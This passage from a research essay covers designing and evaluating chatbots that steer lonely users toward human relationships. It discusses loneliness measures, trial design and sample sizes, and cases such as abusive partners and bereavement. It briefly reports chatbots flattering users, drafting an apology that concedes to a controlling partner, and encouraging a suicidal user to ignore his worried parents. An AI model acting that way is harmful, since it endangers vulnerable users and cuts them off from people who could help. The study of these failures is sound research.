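| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Totals run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 suggests social isolation.

Because the bands are wide, someone who goes from eight friends to five keeps the same score. A monthly text and a daily visit also count the same. James Lubben designed the scale for older adults, and Boston College's *Description of the LSNS* describes it as a measure of perceived support. If the man wrongly believes that his sister wouldn't help him, she doesn't count toward that question. Zhao and colleagues used this scale to measure the improvement in perceived support in their trial, in which ChatGPT users went without AI.

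A developer could learn more about contact from the Social Network Schedule, which *Social isolation in mental health* lists as a suitable measure. It covers how many people someone has been in touch with over the past month, how many were daily, weekly or monthly contacts, and how many they can talk to about worries.

Researchers can also ask people to name their confidants. In 1985, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked respondents who they had discussed important matters with over the previous six months. The score is usually the number of names, often with a limit of five or six. Keeping the names lets researchers check whether the same people are listed a year later.

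But the number of people someone names depends on how the survey is run. About 10% of Americans named nobody in 1985, and about 25% did in 2004, which looked like a sharp rise in isolation. Fischer, in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argues that the 2004 answers contradict other data and contain serious anomalies. According to *Social Isolation by Design* (2026), the survey's long list of questions may have discouraged people from naming anyone, and a presidential debate may have affected what they thought the question meant.

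In Taiwan, the share of people who named nobody rose from 6% in 1997 to 29% in 2017. *Social Isolation by Design* found that people who want to make a good impression named fewer friends, and suggests that revealing the names of close friends to a stranger can seem improper in Taiwan. The people someone names also aren't always close to them. *Weak ties and the core discussion network* (Small, 2013) found that people regularly discuss important matters with people who aren't important to them.

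The wording of a question can affect how many friends a user reports more than the chatbot does. Marsden, Fekete and Baum (2019), in *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research*, report that a single question about good friends produced a median of four. In a different year, separate questions about close friends at work, in the neighbourhood and elsewhere added up to a median of eight. The separate questions probably reminded people of friends they would otherwise have forgotten.

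If a support chatbot spends weeks asking a user about colleagues, neighbours and football, he may name more people in a survey even if he hasn't made any new friends. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same reminders before they answer and by asking when they last spoke to each person.

The table shows how changes in the man's life might affect three of these measures.

| What changes | UCLA loneliness | Lubben scale | Number of people he confides in |
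|---|---|---|---|
| He gets back in touch with his sister and confides in her | Probably falls | Rises by up to 3 | Rises by 1 |
| Their monthly calls become weekly | May fall | No change | No change |
| He stops hearing from two of his eight friends | May rise | May not change | Falls only if he confided in them |
| He starts confiding in a companion chatbot every night | May fall | No change | No change, unless he stops confiding in someone |

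No single measure captures all four changes, so a trial needs a measure of loneliness, a count of ties, and a record of how often people are in touch.

### Daily surveys, phone records and the friends themselves

Short daily surveys are a good way to record contact because people don't have to remember a whole month. Zhao and colleagues sent participants eleven such surveys and counted their interactions, but a simple count gives a conversation with a cashier the same weight as one with a sister. To measure human ties, it would be better to ask whether the person had a conversation that mattered with someone they know. People may also skip the survey on their worst days, and answering every evening might remind them to call someone.

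Phone data could help check what people say. A call log would show whether a user rang his sister and for how long, and location data could show whether he spent Tuesday evening at football. These records don't depend on his memory or his wish to please, but they are easy to misread. Twenty calls in a week might mean that he and his sister have grown close, or that their father is in hospital. The log also misses calls he makes through other apps, and location data can't show whether anyone at football talked to him. For most people, I expect a few good questions to be more useful than these records.

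Phone records are therefore best as a check on survey answers in a small group of volunteers.

Researchers could also ask his sister how often the two of them talk, whether she would turn to him for help, and whether she is glad he calls. Only she can say whether the relationship has become better for her. The trials of Remini and the Japanese family chatbot questioned both people. But users will tend to nominate people they get on with, and a sister who knows about the study may call more often because of it.

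All these methods can collect information about people who never agreed to take part. A list of confidants might reveal that the man's colleague has a sick father, and a call log contains the number of everyone he rings. Researchers can limit the intrusion by letting him use initials or nicknames, storing call counts but not phone numbers, and never asking what a friend told him. If they want to hear from his sister, he can pass her an invitation. She should be able to refuse without the researchers telling him.

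### Choosing what to compare

The most direct test of bridging is to randomly assign users to a bridging version or an ordinary version of the same chatbot. Both versions should be equally warm and equally willing to disagree, because otherwise the trial might only measure the effect of flattery. A difference in users' ties would then come from the bridging. But this design can't show whether either version is better than no chatbot. If both take time away from friends, and the bridging version takes less, it will look good in the comparison even though its users have less contact with friends than they would without a chatbot.

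A group with no chatbot, which Fang and colleagues didn't have, would answer that question. But people in such a group may use a chatbot anyway, and withholding one from people in distress could be unkind. Zhao and colleagues also point out that as people who don't use AI become rarer, it will be harder to study what happens when someone starts using it.

Periods without AI avoid that problem because the participants already use it. They show what changes when people lose a tool they use routinely, but not how their first year of using it affected them. Two weeks may also be too short for a lapsed friendship to recover, and getting people to comply is hard. Among those who finished the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of the two-week group stayed off AI for the whole period, compared with 92% of the group asked to stop for one day. Researchers should still compare everyone by the group they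 were originally assigned to, since people who manage two weeks may differ from those who give up.

Random encouragement suits a feature that people can turn on or off. The developer shows a random half of users an invitation to try bridging, and anyone in either half can use it. Suppose 40% of the invited users turn it on, compared with 10% of the others. The invitation has changed what 30% of people do, so researchers can divide the difference in average outcomes between the two halves by 0.3 to estimate the effect on those people. This leaves the choice to users, but it works only if the invitation has no effect of its own. An invitation worded "Is there someone you've been meaning to call?" might prompt a call from someone who never turns the feature on.

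### How many people a trial needs

The effects are likely to be small, so trials need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about this many people:

$$n=\frac{15.7}{d^2}\,(1-r^2)$$

Here $d$ is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end. A high $r$ helps because adjusting for people's starting scores then removes much of the variation unrelated to the chatbot.

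| Difference to detect | People per group, no starting measure | $r=0.73$ | $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 81 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 183 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 733 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,933 | 2,261 |

A study needs about 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1, which is about the size Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness. It needs 565 per group if a starting measure correlates at 0.8 with the final one. That correlation is realistic over a few weeks. In the 28-day experiment, loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, with a regression coefficient of 0.88. People change more over a year, and Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73.

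Contact can be harder to measure than loneliness. Marsden and colleagues cite an estimate that the General Social Survey's questions about how often people socialise have a reliability of 0.5 to 0.6, which means nearly half the variation in answers is noise. With a reliability of 0.55, a true difference of 0.1 would look like 0.07, and the correlation between starting and later answers could be no higher than about 0.55. Detecting the difference would then require about 2,000 people in each group.

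Averaging several daily surveys reduces the noise. If one person's answers on any two days correlate at only 0.3, the average of eleven days would correlate at about 0.8 with the average of another eleven, as long as the person's life hadn't changed in between.

Some questions need far larger trials. Testing whether the effect is 0.1 larger for the lonelier half of users takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.1. In the example of random encouragement, an effect of 0.1 on those who respond to the invitation becomes a difference of 0.03 between the invited and uninvited halves. Even with a correlation of 0.8, each half would need about 6,300 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a trial that size, but few university researchers could.

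### Answers that please and people who leave

After a bridging chatbot has asked a man about his sister for two months, he can guess which answers researchers hope for in a survey about his family. He might exaggerate how often he and his sister talk, particularly if the same chatbot asks the questions. It would be better for an outside research team to run the survey and mix in unrelated questions about topics such as sleep and work. If users of the bridging version also report better sleep, which the chatbot never discussed, they may just be answering every question more positively.

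A bridging trial could give both groups a new feature, just as Zhao and colleagues had both groups give up AI for a time. One group's chatbot would ask about people, and the other's might ask about hobbies.

Dropout can be even more misleading, because it can make bridging seem to work when it has no effect. Suppose 30% of the people in each group have nobody to confide in, and bridging changes nothing. In the ordinary group, a tenth of both the isolated people and the others drop out, so the share with nobody stays at 30%. In the bridging group, half of those with nobody leave because they find the questions painful, along with a tenth of the others. Only 19% of those who remain have nobody. The chatbot seems to have cut isolation by more than a third, but the share fell only because more of the isolated people left.

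Statistical corrections for dropout help only if researchers have measured whatever made people leave. Following up with everyone, including those who have deleted the app, works better. Paying people for the final survey whether or not they still use the chatbot should get more of them to respond. Researchers can also report how the result would change if everyone they couldn't reach had done badly.

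### What simulated users can show

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by testing the chatbot on users simulated by another language model. Thousands of these conversations take hours instead of months and put no real users at risk. They are good for finding out what a chatbot says, as Nepal and colleagues did with scripted users who refused help up to ten times. A developer could use simulated conversations to check before every release that the chatbot doesn't nag, side against a user's relatives or turn cold when a user says they have nobody.

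Simulated users are much weaker evidence of what a real user would do next. A simulated man can report that he rang his sister and that it went well, but no call took place. The model generated that outcome, and its simulated users may take sensible advice more often than real people do. The simulated patients in the CARE trial reacted in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so simulated users can misrepresent the very behaviour a test is meant to measure.

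Better models may make more accurate predictions. To check, a developer could run a real trial, keep the results private because a model may have been trained on reports of published trials, and use simulated users to predict them. If the simulation correctly predicted how many people sent a message, how many got an answer and how many were still in touch after six months, across several different trials, developers could place some trust in it for similar chatbots and users. Until then, a bad result with simulated users is a good reason to fix a chatbot before release, but a chatbot that does well still needs to be tested with people.

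### A trial a developer could run

The following trial would compare a bridging version of a chatbot with an ordinary one for a year.

1. The developer invites adults who have recently used the chatbot for comfort or advice. The invitation explains that the study compares two versions and that one of them may ask about the people in their lives.
2. Everyone answers eleven short daily surveys over two weeks, completes the 20-item UCLA scale, and lists the people they have been in touch with that month, under nicknames if they prefer.
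3. A computer assigns each person at random to one of the versions. Both offer the same help in a crisis.
4. An outside team repeats all the measures after eight weeks, six months and a year, and follows up with people who have stopped using the chatbot.
5. A random fifth of users get an invitation to pass on to someone they named, who can answer a few questions in private.

The main outcome, measured at six months, would be the number of days on which people had a meaningful conversation with someone they know. The researchers would preregister this choice and set a limit on how much lonelier users of the bridging version could become before the trial counted as a failure. If contact rose at eight weeks but not at six months, the chatbot would have prompted some calls without building lasting ties.

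Each group would need about 733 people at the end to detect a difference of 0.1, if the daily averages are as stable as loneliness is over a year. If 30% drop out, the developer would need to recruit about 1,050 per group. The dropout rate may be higher, given how few Character.AI users came back for the second survey by Zhang and colleagues.

The trial wouldn't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. To test that, the developer could ask for volunteers at the end of the year and pay a random half of them to go without AI for a few weeks.

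Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 for completing all their surveys. Paying 2,100 people that amount for each of the four rounds would cost about $187,000, plus the researchers' time.

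## When redirecting is the wrong goal, and what is owed to the other people

A trial like that could find that bridging helps the average user and still miss the people it harms. In the invented eight-week example, the man in the new city had a sister who was busy but kind. Other users will name someone who frightens them, or have just lost the person they would have called, or already see as many people as they can handle.

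A chatbot may have reason to avoid suggesting a particular person, to wait, or to drop the subject altogether, and confusing these does harm. If a teenager says he can't tell his father something and the chatbot concludes that he wants no help from anyone, it won't suggest his aunt or his teachers either. A woman who says she likes her own company has no way to stop a chatbot that raises the subject again every week.

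### When the nearest person is the danger

Suppose a woman refuses to let her boyfriend see her phone's location at all times. He is hurt, and she asks a chatbot to help her write an apology. Helping with a message is an ordinary form of redirecting, and a developer who measured reconciliations would count this as a success.

In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave this request to seven language models in nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Some replies contradicted themselves. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash explained that the boyfriend's argument was a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter in which she agreed to turn on location sharing.

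Chang and colleagues say a good reply describes the behaviour as control, tells her she is not to blame and leaves the decision to her. They also want the chatbot to decline to write the letter. That advice is less certain, because she may know better than any chatbot what he will do tonight if she doesn't apologise. The chatbot could start by asking her what she expects to happen if she sends nothing.

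She may still badly need other people, since controlling partners often cut women off from their friends. A friend she has stopped seeing, or a domestic violence service, could matter more to her than to most users. But a man who tracks her location may also read her phone, and he could be the first to see a notification asking whether she has called her friend. The chatbot should find out who else can see the conversation before it offers reminders or saves a draft.

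A gay sixteen-year-old in a hostile home has the same problem with his phone and even less chance of leaving. Suggesting that he talk to his parents is dangerous if the conversation could get him thrown out. The Trevor Project (2026), a US charity that runs crisis services, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 13 to 24 for its *2025 U.S. National Survey on the Mental Health of LGBTQ+ Young People*. Only 52% called their home supportive of their identity, but 85% of those in school had at least one supportive adult there. The charity recruited partly through LGBTQ+ organisations and its own outreach, so it probably missed many teenagers who have told nobody, and the 85% figure may overstate this boy's chances of finding support. Still, the chatbot could ask whether there is a teacher he trusts, and help him work out how much to say.

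Online spaces are easier to find, and 77% of respondents had a supportive one. But 10% of young people had attempted suicide in the past year whether or not they had such a space. The rate was 8% among those with a supportive home and 12% among those without one. Teenagers in trouble may be more likely to look for support online, which would hide any benefit. Even so, a chatbot shouldn't assume that finding a teenager a forum has solved the problem.

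When a user refuses outside help, chatbots don't always keep looking for someone else who could help. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios by clinicians. An automated judge checked, among other things, whether each chatbot avoided encouraging emotional dependence on itself and helped to reduce it. Chatbots failed this test 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager declined outside help than when the teenager accepted it. The difference shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to encourage support from trusted people and avoid dependence. The improvement is not very surprising, because those instructions came close to describing the test, but it suggests that developers can fix much of the problem with similar instructions.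 When the boy rules out his father, the chatbot can accept that and ask who would be safer.

### When the moment is wrong

Suppose a student learns from photographs that her four closest friends have gone on holiday without her. If the chatbot immediately asks who else she could talk to, she has to think of the friends who just left her out, and the question may feel like another rejection. That night the chatbot should let her feel hurt, and perhaps talk her out of sending all four a furious message.

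The chatbot shouldn't wait too long, though. If the theory of self-perpetuating loneliness is right, she may start to expect the same treatment from everyone. After a few days the chatbot could ask about someone who had nothing to do with the holiday, such as a cousin or a girl from choir, and suggest something small that the person is unlikely to refuse. Whether she should go back to the four friends depends on whether this was one thoughtless weekend or the latest of many.

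A man whose wife died three weeks ago may have plenty of visitors. He misses her, and suggesting that he meet new people treats her as replaceable. The chatbot could ask what she was like. If it mentions anyone else, it might mention someone who knew her, because they can tell him things about her that he has never heard.

He may need more help connecting with other people in four or five months, when the visitors have gone back to their own lives. The chatbot could ask now whether he would like it to raise the subject then. Waiting is a mistake only if he is in danger. If he talks about wanting to die, the chatbot should bring up human help that night, even if the timing is awkward.

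### When the user has enough company

An autistic woman who spends all day in a busy office may be too tired to socialize by evening. She tells a chatbot about the medieval maps she collects, and she would like it to stop asking about her colleagues. If the chatbot has asked once whether she wants more company and she has said no, it should drop the subject until she raises it herself. Otherwise she has to work at seeming sociable when she could be resting from it.

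A designer could also wrongly assume that autistic people don't want friends. Someone who finds social lunches exhausting might love to write to another map collector once a week. So it's worth asking users whether they want friends, without assuming that friendship involves parties, phone calls or eye contact.

An 84-year-old who can't manage the stairs can't join a walking club, but people can ring or visit her, and she may want them to. Others can easily mistake her for someone who needs no more company. In the trial of housebound older adults described earlier, video sessions with a coach who helped them plan social contact reduced loneliness more than a friendly visitor did. If nobody rings tonight, a chatbot's company may also be worth more to her than to someone with many social plans.

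### Who gains most from a machine's company

Two recent analyses of older adults suggest that people with little human contact gain the most. For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, users with relatively few human ties scored 1.61 points lower than similar non-users. Among people with relatively many ties, the difference was 0.67 points.

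This is a single survey, so people who were already less lonely may have been more willing to try the technology. People with many social ties were presumably not very lonely to begin with, so there was less room for a difference. Spending time with an AI can also improve scores on this scale without any new human contact.

Among the AI users in the survey, each extra point on a scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after Chen and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI. An isolated person may therefore have the most to gain from a chatbot but still do badly if they come to depend on it, though loneliness may also make people more likely to become dependent.

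Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, studied 67 people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and had a small talking robot for four weeks. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women. Loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale. Murayama and Takase grouped participants by whether they had contact with others at least four times a week, one to three times, or less than once. Loneliness fell about 2.1 points more with each step down in contact, a result that was only just statistically significant. This before-and-after analysis had no control group, and Murayama and Takase call the finding a hypothesis for future trials.

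It is also doubtful evidence for chatbots, because human operators controlled the robot and it let people talk to their families. For the woman who can't manage the stairs, this evidence may support using a machine to connect her with other people as much as giving her a machine to talk to.

In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users found that having few ties was associated with lower well-being just as strongly among those who used chatbots for companionship. The survey covered adults of all ages on an entertainment platform and measured well-being broadly, not just loneliness. We can't tell which result is the better guide until a trial randomly assigns chatbot use among both people with few ties and people with many.

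Teenagers' accounts suggest that one chatbot can push people toward human relationships or away from them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers. One user found it less awkward to try out new pronouns with a chatbot than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then had the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common either experience is.

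The same effect can be good for one person and bad for another. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, some young adults said that an AI partner had given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Higher standards could help the woman with the controlling boyfriend, but probably not a man who already rejects everyone after one dull date.

### What it costs to be the friend

The welfare formula set out earlier counts only the user's welfare. It leaves out the strain that supporting the man puts on his sister, who is in the middle of a divorce and on the phone with her frightened brother.

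Brolin, Hanson and colleagues (2023), in *Adolescent Young Carers Who Provide Help and Support to Friends*, surveyed 7,146 people aged 15 to 17 in six European countries. Of these, 1,121 were supporting a friend or someone else outside the family with a health condition, most often a mental health problem. Most carers felt stressed about it and couldn't stop thinking about their responsibilities. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), those who supported only friends rated their own health at 2.94, compared with 2.74 for those who cared only for family and 2.41 for those who cared for nobody. They got less support than those who looked after relatives. Young people with troubles of their own may choose friends with similar troubles, so caring may not explain the whole difference in health.

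Many people want to help but don't know how. In *A qualitative exploration of young people's mental health needs*, students in rural and regional Australia felt weighed down by supporting their friends and were very keen to learn to do it better. A parent called their efforts "the blind leading the blind". A chatbot that sends a suicidal student to her best friend and does nothing more may leave both of them in trouble.

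Yet most of the carers Brolin and colleagues surveyed also felt good about caring, and said it taught them useful things. In the study of close friends described earlier, people who gave more support rated the friendship more highly. These findings fit the idea that asking for help can bring people closer, but neither study tested it by having some people ask for help and others not. People probably enjoy being asked for help when they can give it and can sometimes say no.

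People in distress often already worry about burdening others. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* avoided confiding in people who cared about them because they didn't want to burden them with their problems. A chatbot that warns them about the strain on friends would make this worse. It would be better to help the man ask in a way that lets his sister choose when to talk, for instance by texting, "Dad's news has hit me hard. Could you talk tonight, or would Sunday be easier?"

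A chatbot also owes it to her to limit how much of his support it hands over. It can suggest that he talk to a footballer about the bad nights and to her about their father. It can ask him how her divorce is going, to remind him to ask her. It can also keep answering him at half past one, so that he doesn't call her when she is least able to talk. The rule for fading would be fairer if it also took into account whether the people who had taken over were coping.

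### One side of the story

The chatbot's only information about the sister comes from her brother, usually on nights when he is upset. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young US adults want AI to help them cope with emotions, one participant asked for a chatbot that wouldn't make the other person "feel like a villain". Another felt more confident in a dispute after ChatGPT agreed with him, and told the other person they could ask it together. Another time, he apologised because it said he was wrong. He relied on ChatGPT to judge who was right, though it had only his side of the story.

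An exploratory analysis by Cheng and colleagues suggests that flattering replies are less likely to get users to consider the other person's perspective, and they may do damage partly through this omission. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) discusses a far graver case, from a lawsuit against OpenAI over a user's suicide. When he told ChatGPT that his parents were worried about him, it emphasised that he owed nobody anything and didn't have to reply to their messages or contact them on their birthdays. Advice like that could protect a gay teenager from a cruel father, but here it helped to dismiss people who had noticed that something was wrong.

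The usual remedy is to ask about the other person's side, which would suit the man and his sister. It would be bad for the woman whose boyfriend wants her location, because she has already taken his side against herself. A chatbot that explains everyone's behavior kindly will sometimes make a dangerous person seem only hurt. Chang and colleagues found that the five models that sometimes wrote her letter were no more likely to refuse when the boyfriend said an ex had cheated on him than when he talked only about love.

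So before a chatbot asks a user to see the other person's side, it should find out what happens when the user says no to that person. If the sister sulks for a day, a generous interpretation may help. If the woman is afraid, the chatbot should stop offering her explanations for her boyfriend's behaviour. In both cases, it can judge the behaviour the user describes more safely than anyone's character. It can tell the woman that checking where she is all day is controlling, because she has described him doing that, but three unanswered texts aren't enough to conclude that a sister is selfish.

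Hearing from both people would help in ordinary quarrels. Couples in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) used a chatbot together and often saw it as a neutral go-between. But a woman can't speak freely in a chat that her controlling boyfriend is reading.

People may object to being discussed with a chatbot. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) quotes a man who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" when he argued with his girlfriend. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people, most of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for personal advice. One participant thought that asking a chatbot about communication or intimacy would violate the other person's consent.

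People have always talked about their friends without permission, and advice would be impossible otherwise, but now a company may store what they say. Bridging adds to the problem, because a chatbot that remembers which footballer has a sick father stores medical news about the family of someone who may never have used it. One of the young adults in the coping study avoided this by writing about "person A and person B". A chatbot could suggest doing the same, and let users delete what it remembers about anyone.

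### When there is nowhere to send someone

People who favour bridging can accept most of these objections and still defend the goal, because new acquaintances count as human ties too and not everyone has to be sent back to their family. If the father is unsafe, there may be an aunt, a youth group or a helpline. If the sister is exhausted, the man needs more people so that each carries less.

This answer works well in a city with a youth centre and a decent bus service, but less well where groups are scarce or too expensive to reach, as some people in the PALS trial found. One lesbian participant in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues lived in a rural, religious area and said she would be more comfortable asking a chatbot about her gender than the people around her. Giving her more choice within ten miles might only add people she has reason to avoid.

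Helplines can reach people who live far from other support, but they can close. The US crisis line 988 had an option for LGBTQ+ people under 25 until the government ended it in July 2025. The Trevor Project's *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People* reports that 18% of those who knew about the option had used it, with a higher rate of 23% in rural areas. It also cites earlier research on a similar service, in which 26% of users said they wouldn't have contacted any other helpline and 48% weren't sure. A chatbot is right to keep giving out the general number, but it can't assume that the person will call.

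Many young people have already turned to chatbots. The Trevor Project's *Latest Research* reports that 40% of LGBTQ+ participants in one study had used one for mental health support. If a chatbot can't find suitable support within the user's reach, it should say so and keep them company, without implying that they haven't tried hard enough. It might also help the user and their existing friends support each other. The Australian students wanted to learn how to do this, and the kind of practice that improved novice counsellors' replies needs only a phone and an internet connection.
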